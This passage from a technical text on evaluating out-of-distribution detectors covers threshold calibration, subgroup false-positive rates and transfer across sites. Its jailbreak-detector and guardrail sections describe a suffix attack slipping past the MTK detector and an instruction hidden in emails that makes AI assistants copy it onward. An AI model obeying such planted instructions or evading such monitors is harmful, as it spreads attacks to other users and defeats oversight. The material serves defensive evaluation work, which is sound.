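If the distribution of ID scores were known, the threshold could be calculated without calibration data. For example, the squared Mahalanobis distance of normally distributed features follows a chi-squared distribution if the true mean and covariance are known. With 768 features, 5% of inputs would score above about 834. But the detector in the earlier example estimates the mean and covariance from 50,000 examples, so that threshold would flag about 9.3% of new inputs even if the features were exactly normal, which real features are not.

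Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, had a better case for this shortcut. They use a continuous normalising flow, a generative model that turns random noise into images through a reversible process. A perfect flow, run backwards on an image from the training distribution, produces noise whose values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their detector measures how far the values depart from a normal distribution and how strongly they are correlated. Statistical theory describes how both measures behave for true random noise, so the threshold could in principle come from theory.

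Bomatter and colleagues nevertheless calibrate on ID images, and their results show why this is necessary. Their flow failed to turn large patches of plain background into Gaussian noise, so the detector gave high scores to some ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With a threshold derived from theory, the detector would treat every such flaw as evidence that the image is OOD.

To combine the two measures, the detector converts each one into its rank among calibration images, expressed as a fraction, and takes the larger fraction as its score. A threshold of 0.95 on this score gives an FPR above 5%. If the measures were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of ID images.

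If the measures are independent, raising the threshold to √0.95, about 0.975, would correct for this. The correction was only slightly too strict on CIFAR-10, but it was much too strict when Bomatter and colleagues instead combined two measures that both test for normality. If two measures always agreed, the FPR would be 2.5% instead of 5%.

Their solution is to divide the calibration images in half, using one half to compute the ranks and the other to set the threshold. This requires no assumption about how the measures are related, and the realized FPR on CIFAR-10 test images stayed close to the target for both pairs of measures.

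The theorem that accompanies this method guarantees far less than the measurements show. It uses the DKW inequality, and with 5,000 calibration images and 90% confidence it guarantees only that the FPR is within about 13 percentage points of the target. The conformal rule and the beta distribution give a stronger guarantee, and they apply directly because the images used to set the threshold were not used to compute the ranks. With 2,500 such images and a 5% target, the standard deviation of the realized FPR is about 0.4 points.

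### The detection rate

A detector that scored inputs at random would satisfy all the guarantees above, but with a 5% false-positive target it would detect only about 5% of OOD inputs.

A detector can meet its FPR target and still miss most OOD images. In Reehorst and Schniter's tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a Mahalanobis detector set to a 5% FPR flagged only 5.1% of images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 4.3% of images from ImageNet. At the same FPR, their own detector, which combines 24 scores, flagged more than 95% of each set, but only 54.3% of images from CIFAR-100, which are much more like those in CIFAR-10.

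A single detector's detection rate can vary widely between out-of-distribution datasets. Magesh and colleagues tested the energy score on one CIFAR-10 network with the false-positive rate fixed at 10%. It detected 96.9% of LSUN images but only 42.4% of images of house numbers.

No calibration procedure that uses only ID data can guarantee a detection rate, because that rate depends on the OOD inputs. Magesh and colleagues state that a theoretical guarantee on detection is impossible without prior information about those inputs. Chen and colleagues note that controlling false positives doesn't limit how many unsafe inputs a detector misses. Bomatter and colleagues had to assume that OOD images turn into normally distributed noise with the wrong variance in order to derive a miss rate. They also found checkerboard patterns in the noise from some photographs of house numbers, which don't fit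 that assumption.

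## Checking the rate in subgroups and on other datasets

An FPR can match its target overall and still be far from it in every group of inputs. Suppose 900 of the clinic's 1,000 test photographs come from one camera and 100 from another. The detector flags 18 of the 900 and 32 of the 100. The overall FPR is 50 out of 1,000, which matches the 5% target, but the FPR is 2% on the first camera and 32% on the second.

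The overall FPR is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the ID inputs:

overall FPR = sum over all groups of (share of ID inputs × FPR in the group)

A small group has little effect on the overall FPR. If a group makes up 5% of the ID inputs, the detector could flag every input in that group and no others, and the overall FPR would be 5%. Collecting more test data would only narrow the confidence interval around the overall FPR.

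As with the inked photographs, the overall FPR changes with the mix of cameras, even if the FPR for each camera stays the same.

### Small and large boxes

In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) show how a shared threshold can also reduce detection. They study networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and assign it a class. The OOD detector must decide whether the object in each box belongs to a known class.

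In the simplest example, half of the boxes are small and half are large. The OOD score is a distance that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For ID boxes, its mean is 10 if the box is small and 0 if it is large. For OOD boxes, the means are 2 units higher, at 12 and 2, so OOD boxes of either size are equally easy to tell from ID boxes of the same size.

A single threshold *t* that accepts 95% of all ID boxes must satisfy

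½ Φ(t − 10) + ½ Φ(t) = 0.95

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The solution is t = 11.28. Almost every large ID box scores below that, so all the false positives fall on small boxes. Separate thresholds would lie 1.645 above each ID mean, at 11.645 and 1.645.

| | Small ID boxes flagged | Large ID boxes flagged | Small OOD boxes caught | Large OOD boxes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
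| One threshold | 10% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| Separate thresholds | 5% | 5% | 64% | 64% |

The overall FPR is 5% in both rows. Separate thresholds raise the overall detection rate from 38% to 64%, but detect fewer of the small OOD boxes.

AUROC rises too, from 71% to 92%, when the detector ranks each box only among ID boxes of its own size. With one ranking for all boxes, half of the pairs contain an OOD box and an ID box of the same size, and the OOD box scores higher in 92% of them. In another quarter, the OOD box is small and the ID box is large, and the OOD box almost always scores higher. In the remaining quarter, the sizes are reversed, and the OOD box almost always scores lower. The average is ½ × 92% + ¼ × 100% + ¼ × 0%, or 71%.

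### Measured gaps between groups

Lee, Park and Kang found gaps of this kind in real images. They sorted boxes into eight groups, by four levels of size and by whether the box touched the edge of the image. Their score was a Mahalanobis distance computed from features inside the box. With one threshold and a 5% target, the FPR across groups ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and from 0% to 36.6% on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes.

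About 87% of the ID boxes in BDD100K were in one stratum, the smallest boxes away from the edge, so the overall FPR mostly reflected the rate in that stratum.

Grouping by size alone raised the AUROC on PASCAL-VOC from 74.2% to 91.8%, but on BDD100K it left one stratum with an FPR of 36.2%. Adding edge contact brought the FPR in every BDD100K stratum to between 2.6% and 5.3%. An evaluator who checked only the four sizes would have missed the high FPR, because a few boxes at the edge were mixed with many others of the same size.

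The other scores they tested had the same problem. For each one, they set a single threshold that accepted 95% of ID boxes and looked at strata with at least 200 ID boxes. The worst stratum had an FPR between 9.1% and 14.2% on PASCAL-VOC, depending on the score, and between 13.5% and 66.8% on BDD100K. Maximum softmax probability had a worst-stratum FPR of 46.0% on BDD100K.

### A guarantee for each group

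The conformal rule can control the FPR in each group if the detector compares a new input only with calibration inputs from the same group. For every group *g*, it then guarantees

P(flag | the input is ID and belongs to g) ≤ α

The proof is the same as for the overall rate, but it uses only one group's scores. It requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs from its own group. Statisticians call calibrating each group separately Mondrian calibration. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the guarantee to other kinds of error and lets each group have its own target, provided the groups don't overlap. For example, the clinic could allow a 2% FPR on one camera and 8% on the other.

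Lee, Park and Kang point out that their data may not meet the condition, because their calibration boxes came from images on which the object-finding network had trained, and boxes within one image depend on each other. They kept those images separate from the ones used to compute the class means and covariance, and they checked the result on new ID images. Across two kinds of network and three target rates, no stratum's FPR was above the range that chance would explain. It was below that range in 23 of 93 cases, although chance would put only about 5% of cases outside it in either direction. Some of the thresholds were therefore too strict and probably reduced detection.

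Group-wise calibration also keeps the overall FPR steady when the mix of groups changes, because every group has the same rate. It doesn't protect against changes within a group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) makes this distinction for classifiers that return a set of possible labels. When the proportions of the groups changed, the share of the worst group's sets that contained the correct label varied by at most 2.4 percentage points. The study left the data within each group unchanged, so its results don't show what would happen if the clinic replaced a camera's lens.

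### What grouping costs

Each group needs enough calibration data of its own. Two groups in BDD100K had only 68 and 97 calibration boxes, too few for a conformal detector with a 1% target to flag anything. With 68 boxes and a 5% target, the middle 90% of the beta distribution for the realized FPR runs from about 1.2% to 9.0%.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) proposes moving each group's threshold part of the way towards the overall one. The smaller the group, the further its threshold moves. This makes the thresholds for small groups more stable, but gives up the exact guarantee for each group.

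Grouping can also discard evidence. Lee, Park and Kang found that it lowered the AUROC on BDD100K from 95.8% to 94.4% with one of the two networks. Only 2.7% of the ID boxes touched the edge of the image, compared with about a third of the OOD boxes. Under a single threshold, touching the edge made a box more likely to be flagged as unknown, which helped detection. Ranking edge boxes only against each other removed that advantage. The OOD images came from different photo collections, so the difference in edge contact may only reflect how people framed the pictures. If unknown objects also tended to appear at the edge in deployment, the evidence would be worth keeping.

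The detector must also identify which group an input belongs to. If it assigns a photograph from a high-scoring camera to the group for a low-scoring camera, it will apply too low a threshold and probably flag the photograph.

### Choosing the groups to check

The subgroups that matter may be defined by age or sex rather than equipment. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six methods on scans of healthy brains to mark tissue that looked abnormal. On a separate set of healthy adults, every method wrongly marked more tissue in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. Normal changes in the ageing brain probably cause the age effect.

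The thresholds in that test were chosen to maximise agreement with expert outlines of real lesions, so there was no target FPR to exceed. Frotscher and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds for different groups may help. Age-specific thresholds would need care, because a higher threshold for older patients would also accept changes that resemble ageing but are caused by disease.

No detector can have a 5% FPR in every subset of ID inputs, because one such subset is the inputs above the threshold, and the detector flags all of them. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), which looks for unusual objects in astronomical spectra, calibrates separately for each predicted class with a 5% target. Among spectra with high anomaly scores, its false-alarm rate was closer to 25%. Some concentration of false alarms at high scores is unavoidable and doesn't mean that the calibration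 failed. Evaluators should choose groups by properties that don't depend on the score, such as the camera, the patient's age or the language of a prompt, and should name the groups before looking at the results.

When an evaluator checks many groups, the worst result will look bad partly by chance. Suppose eight groups each have a true FPR of 5% and the evaluator tests 200 inputs from each. Nearly half of the time, at least one group will have a measured FPR of 7.5% or more. Using 99.4% confidence intervals instead of 95% intervals keeps the chance that any of the eight intervals misses its group's true rate to about 5%.

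Intervals should also be wider when inputs are related. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) compares a deepfake detector's calibration error on its worst demographic group with its error over all video frames. The frames show only 70 people, so the study computes its intervals by resampling people instead of frames. A clinic should resample patients in the same way.

### Ordinary inputs from another source

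Inputs from a new source may differ from the calibration data in ways that don't correspond to any known group. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish genuine chest X-rays from computer-generated ones. They set the threshold by applying the conformal rule, with a 5% target, to 3,000 genuine X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. The classifier flagged 110 of 2,297 other genuine NIH X-rays, or 4.8%. At the same threshold, it flagged 568 of 957 genuine X-rays from Open-I, an Indiana University collection, or 59.4%.

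They also tested a second classifier, which used features from a medical image model. It flagged 4.7% of the NIH X-rays and 15.9% of those from Open-I. The two classifiers performed almost identically on the NIH test, so an evaluator couldn't have predicted from those results that one would produce nearly four times as many false alarms as the other on Open-I.

Whether X-rays from another hospital count as OOD depends on what the evaluator has declared normal, as with the covariate-shifted ImageNet images. This classifier is meant to catch fakes, so a genuine X-ray from Indiana is normal and flagging it is a false positive.

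A threshold can also become too strict on a new dataset. *Doctor Trigger* (2026) set the threshold of a face-verification system on one dataset and applied it to others. With a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, one threshold rejected 6.4% of the unmanipulated faces in a second dataset and none in a third. Over all combinations, the realized rate ranged from zero to about 125 times the target. The third dataset contained only 209 faces, so zero rejections are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.4%, or 14 times the target.

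### Jailbreak detectors and real users

The most thorough test of threshold transfer concerns jailbreak detectors. The one most like an OOD detector is MTK, which *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduced. At each layer of a language model, MTK compares the model's internal state for a new prompt with its states for 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. It records how high the nearest harmless prompts rank among all 1,600. An anomaly detector, fitted only to harmless prompts, then flags any unusual sequence of ranks. MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, and its threshold comes from harmless prompts alone.

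Unlike a pure OOD detector, MTK compares prompts with malicious ones and is meant to detect jailbreaks. Flagging a harmless but strange prompt is correct for an OOD detector but a false alarm for a jailbreak detector. In practice, MTK seems to respond to strangeness. *Beyond AUROC*, by Tehabsim and colleagues, examined one type of attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request. On three of four language models, malicious comparison prompts ranked ahead of the nearest harmless ones less often when the tested prompt was one of these attacks than when it was harmless. MTK's anomaly detector measures departures from the usual pattern, in either direction, rather than how malicious a prompt looks.

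Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, giving 20 combinations of detector and model. Four of the detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) use the model's internal signals. GradSafe compares gradients with those of safe and unsafe prompts, HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal states, and the linear probe is a classifier trained on harmless and malicious examples. The fifth uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, so it resembles an OOD detector based on likelihood.

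They set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. For MTK on Llama-2, the FPR on other Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%. They then used the same thresholds on 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages, ToxicChat and WildChat. MTK's FPR on ToxicChat was 11.6% on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. On WildChat, the FPR exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts but detected only 3.7% of attacks on average.

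Chance explains some of the excess, because a threshold set from 200 prompts is imprecise. One of the 19 rates on WildChat was only 5.2%. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if a detector's inputs had not really changed, its false-positive rate would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations had rates above that level.

To check whether the small calibration set was responsible, they also calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat. This gave a lower FPR on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did, so the source of the prompts mattered, not just their number. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

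Part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe arises because both use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. This makes Dolly prompts score as more typical than they would with an independent detector, which lowers the threshold. It can't explain the perplexity detector's results, which ranged from 12.2% to 17.4% on ToxicChat. Some real users' prompts may also have the wrong label, since an automatic process assigned WildChat's harmless labels.

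MTK had previously passed a different transfer test, but that test was weak because its prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied a quarter of MTK's harmless examples. In the study that introduced MTK, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly flagged only 2% of these prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words. Another detector, SelfDefend, flagged 55%.

### Detection after recalibration

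Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. On other ToxicChat prompts, MTK's FPR fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average detection rate over twelve families of attack also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. With the original threshold on Llama-2, the FPR on ToxicChat was 23.6%, so a flag multiplied the odds that a prompt was an attack by only about 4. After recalibration, it multiplied them by about 11.

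The averages hide large differences between attacks. For the suffix attack on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 91.8% but detected only one of 500 prompts at the recalibrated threshold. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would have meant a detection rate of about 63%. Instead, nearly all of the attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but just below the threshold.

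With the same attack on Llama-2, lowering the threshold until the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection from 11.4% to 100%. A developer who saw only the second result might think the detector reliably catches this attack, when a small error in the threshold would make it miss most attempts.

The original 500 suffix attacks all made essentially the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another set with 850 different requests. MTK detected only 11.2% of these attacks on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, so the low detection rates were not specific to one request. It detected 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests without the suffix.

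This pattern wasn't limited to MTK. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 85% or more and a detection rate below 20%. The comparison isn't a fair ranking of the detectors, because some were adaptations of the original software.

### A guardrail on new templates

Perfect results on a calibration set can be a poor guide to results on other data. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a program that checks emails written by AI assistants. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email that makes an assistant copy it into a reply, which then affects the next assistant. DonkeyRail flags replies that share too much text with earlier emails. It isn't an OOD detector, but its threshold is likewise meant to accept almost all legitimate inputs.

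Xiao had two language models, Luna and Sol, each write 192 legitimate replies for calibration. Some of the tasks explicitly asked for a quotation or the reuse of a template. The threshold was just above the fourth-highest score, which allowed at most three alerts, but there were none because the highest scores were tied.

The test used 192 new legitimate replies per model, with the same broad task types but new request templates and a new format for the source emails. DonkeyRail flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). In an earlier experiment, where calibration and test replies shared the same templates, the calibrated threshold had produced no false alarms. An evaluator who split one collection at random would have seen only the earlier result.

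If all 192 calibration replies had been independent, zero alerts would have put the true FPR below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 24 templates. If replies from one template tend to be flagged together, the evidence is closer to zero alerts in 24 trials, and the upper limit is about 12%. That range includes Luna's result but not Sol's, so allowing for related replies isn't enough to bound the FPR when the source changes. The experiment changed both the templates and the email format, so it doesn't show which change caused the false alarms.

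The stricter threshold also made DonkeyRail much less useful. At the default threshold, it caught 11 of 19 Luna replies that carried a working instruction to two later assistants, but it also flagged 70 of the 192 legitimate replies. After calibration, it caught one of the 19 (5.3%), a lower rate than the 7.8% of legitimate replies it flagged, although 19 cases are too few for a precise comparison.

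### Testing a frozen threshold

These results suggest fixing the detector and threshold first, then measuring the FPR on ID data from several independent sources. The sources should differ in the ways future sites may differ, such as equipment, staff, dates or users, so five random samples from one hospital count as one source.

The threshold must stay the same for every dataset, unlike the one behind an ID-positive FPR95. With a frozen threshold, the clinic's results might look like this hypothetical table, which gives 95% intervals for a 5% target:

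| ID dataset | Inputs | Flagged | FPR | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clinic, new patients | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% | 4.0% to 6.8% |
| Second clinic, same camera | 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 4.1% to 8.8% |
| Third clinic, different camera | 400 | 88 | 22.0% | 18.2% to 26.3% |
| Public collection | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 2.5% to 6.4% |

The mean of the four rates is 9.3%, which isn't representative of any of the clinics. The third clinic has a false-positive rate of 22%, so the evaluator should report that figure beside the mean. A rate far below the target is also worth checking, because the threshold may be too high to detect many out-of-distribution inputs at that site.

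The first row is a control. If the FPR is already wrong on new inputs from the calibration source, the fault lies in the calibration, not the transfer. In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection, a Mahalanobis threshold gave an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 82.0% on validation data but only 34.3% on test data from the same collection. The paper presents this drop as a failure to transfer between distributions, but it also explains that the validation recordings had supplied the reference for the distances, which made them look too typical. The threshold was therefore set on data the detector had already fitted, which is a common mistake.

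Testing a few sites can't establish the worst-case FPR for all future sites. Suppose the evaluator tests *k* sites, and a new site is exchangeable with them. The new site then has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of having the highest FPR, by the same ranking argument that underlies the conformal p-value. With four tested sites the chance is 20%, and with 19 it is 5%. Thousands of extra photographs from the same four sites wouldn't change this. Real collections of datasets are seldom random samples of future sites, so this calculation is optimistic.

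### Recalibrating at each site

Each site can set its own threshold, and there is good evidence that this often works. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) describes a system that recognises ships by small differences in their radio signals and flags unknown vessels. A threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 20.9% on traffic from at least ten days later. New thresholds based on the first part of the later traffic gave 5.3%, with a detection rate of 88.8%. Across five versions of the network, the new false-alarm rates ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%.

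Recalibration requires data from the site that the evaluator knows to be ID. Confirming this is hardest where an OOD detector is most useful, since unexamined local data may contain the inputs it should flag. Including those inputs in the calibration set raises the threshold. The sample must also be large enough to support the claimed FPR. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates that 150 independent, representative normal items from a factory are too few to establish an FPR below about 2% with 95% confidence.

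The site then needs to check the new threshold on data that wasn't used to choose it. *TRUST* (2026), on breast-cancer screening, chose a threshold using 20% of the data from a new screening population, then applied it once to the remaining 80%. It chose the threshold to meet a target for cancer detection rather than a target FPR, but the same split works for either.

Recalibrating the threshold on local data can correct the FPR without restoring the detector's ability to tell ID from OOD inputs. Shahriyar and colleagues tested this by compressing X-rays as JPEG files, a routine way to save space. At the original threshold, the FPR on genuine NIH X-rays rose to 82.0%. Recalibrating on compressed X-rays lowered it to 6.5%, but detection of one set of generated X-rays fell from 98.7% to 48.6%. Compression had made the two kinds of image more alike, reducing the AUROC from 98.7% to 84.1%. When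 they instead reduced the X-rays' resolution and then restored their original size, the FPR was still 11.7% after recalibration, even though the calibration images had been processed the same way.

A single new threshold also leaves differences in FPR between groups within the site. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) makes this argument about detectors of AI-written text, which can flag some populations of human writers more than others. Once the evaluator chooses an overall detection rate, using the same threshold for every population also determines each population's FPR. Moving the threshold trades false positives against misses but can't make the groups' FPRs equal without making the detector useless. The site needs separate thresholds for the groups, or a better score.

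If the developer relies on local recalibration, the test should cover the whole procedure. The evaluator should fix the score, the number of calibration inputs and the rule for choosing the threshold, then run the procedure at several sites. At each site, the ID data not used for calibration give the realized FPR, and OOD data give the new detection rate. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) argues that calling a model "calibrated" is incomplete without saying where it was calibrated and where the calibration was checked. The frozen-threshold results remain useful for a site that can't collect enough reliable data to recalibrate, because it will have to use the threshold it was given.

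## Choosing out-of-distribution test sets

After measuring the FPR at a threshold, the evaluator still needs the detection rate on a set of OOD inputs. A detector can score well on that set without recognising anything new.

In most tests, the ID and OOD images come from different collections, which differ in more than the objects they show. Suppose the clinic tests its detector on photographs of burns, which its classifier was not trained on, and gets them from a hospital archive that compresses its files heavily. A detector that responded only to compression would flag every burn photograph from the archive and almost none of the clinic's mole photographs, giving it a perfect detection rate and a low FPR. It would still miss a burn photographed at the clinic.

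### Traces of the collection

Neural networks are good at recognising which collection an image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to sort images into three large web collections. It correctly classified 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that 20 human experts averaged only 45.4% on the same task, while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

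Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute much of the networks' success to image size. The collections' images differ in original size, and resizing them all to one size leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. Networks could identify the collection even from computer-generated images with no meaningful content. When the researchers instead grouped photographs by subject, accuracy fell almost to chance.

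In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found that two popular OOD benchmarks, resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet, contained artificial noise from faulty image processing. A score that measured only an image's smoothness detected them surprisingly well, so the researchers built corrected versions.

### Two ways to hold out data

A detector can respond to such traces by accident, but the risk is greater if its developer fits it with OOD images. Liang and colleagues used OOD images to choose ODIN's settings. Lee and Kang note that the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, which combines scores from several layers, has a separate set of layer weights for each OOD dataset. Its 96% detection rate for house numbers may therefore be partly due to fitting on other images of house numbers.

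Developers who fit a detector with images from an OOD dataset usually test it on held-out images from the same dataset. Passing this test shows that the detector hasn't memorised individual images. But a detector that has learned to recognise the dataset will also pass, so the test doesn't show that a detector recognises novelty.

Lee and Kang measured the difference by fitting detectors in two ways and testing them on the same images. They split the ID images into halves A and B and every OOD dataset in half.

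- **Within protocol:** fit the detector on A and the first half of one OOD dataset, then test it on B and the second half of that dataset.
- **Hold-out protocol:** fit the detector on A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets, then run the same test.

They define inflation as the gap between the two results, averaged over the OOD datasets:

inflation = average of (within AUROC − hold-out AUROC)

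The experiments used 11 pretrained ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets, and six kinds of CIFAR-100 network with six OOD datasets. For comparison, Lee and Kang built VarRatio, a score that needs no OOD data. It compares an image's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of its distances to all the class means.

Each cell below gives the within result, then the hold-out result, in percent. Thresholds flag 5% of the in-distribution test images in both protocols.

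| What the developer fits with OOD data | AUROC, ImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | OOD missed, ImageNet | OOD missed, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 → 89.13 | 80.84 → 80.84 | 41.70 → 41.70 | 72.72 → 72.72 |
| One constant | 89.91 → 89.39 | 82.28 → 80.75 | 38.73 → 40.75 | 69.80 → 73.22 |
| Linear score from 13 summary measures | 92.09 → 90.15 | 85.23 → 80.42 | 32.95 → 38.80 | 63.87 → 74.63 |
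| Linear score from all features | 98.91 → 91.65 | 94.51 → 74.70 | 4.98 → 35.32 | 26.20 → 79.84 |

The linear score, in the last row, has the best within results and the largest inflation. On ImageNet, it seems to miss one OOD image in 20, but it misses more than one in three from an unfamiliar dataset. On CIFAR-100, its detection rate falls from 73.8% to 20.2%, so a flag multiplies the odds that an image is OOD by 4 instead of 15. The FPR is 5% in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the drop.

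Fitting on all features still helped somewhat on ImageNet. The linear score's AUROC was 9.78 points above VarRatio's in the within protocol and 2.52 points above it in the hold-out protocol, or about a quarter of the gain. On CIFAR-100, the fitted score did 6.14 points worse on unfamiliar datasets than VarRatio, which used no OOD data.

No single dataset caused the effect. For the linear score on ImageNet, inflation ranged from 2.76 points on OpenImage-O to 15.13 on SSB-hard.

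### When tuning is safe

Detector settings are commonly chosen on the OOD dataset that OpenOOD designates for this purpose, and Lee and Kang found almost no inflation when they did this. They tested a constant that, in some detectors, sets how much the variance of the class distances counts relative to the nearest distance. When they chose it on the designated dataset, the average inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. When they chose it on the dataset about to be tested, as in the table, inflation was 0.52 and 1.53 points.

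The benchmark also reports test results on the designated datasets, so the exception doesn't provide a fully held-out test. It covers only one of the five ImageNet datasets and one of the six for CIFAR-100, so most of the comparison is unaffected. A developer can reasonably tune one number this way, but should test any more flexible fit on a dataset not used for fitting.

### Why the gain disappears

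Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain these results. Lee and Kang gave the same 13 summary measures to networks of increasing size, from 13 parameters to about 540,000. The within AUROC rose from 92.09% to 93.36%, while the hold-out AUROC fell only slightly, from 90.15% to 89.81%.

Inflation depended much more on whether the detector could tell which ID class an image resembled. Suppose an OOD dataset consists of plants, most of which look like a few of ImageNet's flower classes. A detector fitted on these images could learn to flag anything near those classes, which would work on more plants but not on photographs of fabric.

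To test this explanation, Lee and Kang fitted detectors on the list of an image's distances to all the class means, both in its original order and sorted from smallest to largest. In the original order, each distance's position identifies its class. Sorting removes that information but keeps the same numbers. On ImageNet, inflation was 8.33 points with the original list and 3.11 with the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 points with the original list and 6.83 with the sorted one. The original list gave more inflation for all 17 kinds of network.

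"Dataset identity" therefore includes the images' content, style and processing. The experiments don't separate these causes, so matching file formats and image sizes across collections might not remove the inflation.

For a linear score, the loss has a simple geometric form. Let Δ be the line from the average ID image to the average image in the new OOD dataset, measured in feature space after scaling so that the spread is 1 in every direction. A detector fitted on that dataset separates the two groups by the full length of Δ. A detector fitted on other datasets points in their average direction, at an angle θ to Δ, and separates the groups by only the length times cos θ. The difference is

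loss of separation = length of Δ × (1 − cos θ)

If Δ has a length of 3 and θ is 60 degrees, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5, and the AUROC for normally distributed scores falls from about 98% to 86%. Across the ImageNet experiments, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation. The formula assumes that ID and OOD features have the same spread, and it describes neural-network detectors only by analogy.

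Fitting the detector on more datasets reduces the inflation. With the unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, inflation fell from 25.93 points with one other dataset to 16.83 with five. It was still falling at five, but these benchmarks have no more datasets to test where it would stop.

The same caution applies to a classifier trained on outliers. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a varied set of small photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most OOD sets that showed new kinds of object, but not on handwritten digits. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) guards against this problem by dividing its benchmark's OOD datasets into groups and requiring training and test outliers to come from different groups.

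### Earlier tests on unseen sources

Researchers have known since at least 2018 that detectors can fail on new OOD sources. *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed a test with three datasets. The developer fits a detector on ID images, uses one outlier dataset to set its threshold and other parameters, and tests it on a different outlier dataset. Shafaei and colleagues ran this test on 308 combinations of datasets per method.

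One method was an ordinary classifier trained to separate the ID images from the first outlier dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from those two sources, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. Half of the test images were ID, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. If the classifier still accepted nearly all ID images, an accuracy of 68% means it detected only about 36% of the unfamiliar outliers.

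Detectors that use no OOD data avoid this failure, but their results also depend on the test set. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared four such detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and none beat any other on all 16. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only three when the researchers cut the ID training data to a tenth.

The detector that does better on one OOD dataset can do worse on another, as two artificial examples show. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all ID points and far from the boundary between the classes. A distance score separates the OOD points from the ID points perfectly, while softmax confidence is higher for every OOD point than for any ID point, so its AUROC is 0%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points. Softmax confidence then has an AUROC of 100%, and the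 distance score has 32.5%.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing means fitting on all datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. It also matters outside image detection. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that the AUROC of a malicious-prompt classifier fell from 99.6% to 91.2% when the test prompts came from datasets left out of training.

### Holding out classes but not datasets

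*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) adapts cross-validation to OOD detection. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests on each in turn after training on the rest. The paper's "dual" version splits ID and OOD data differently. Every ID class appears in every fold in its usual proportion, but each OOD class appears in only one fold, so a detector trained on outliers is never tested on OOD classes used in its training.

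Mixing the ID classes evenly across folds also prevents artificial false positives. If "dog" is an ID class and one fold contains all the Shih Tzus, a detector trained on the other folds may flag them as OOD, even though the deployed detector would have been trained on them.

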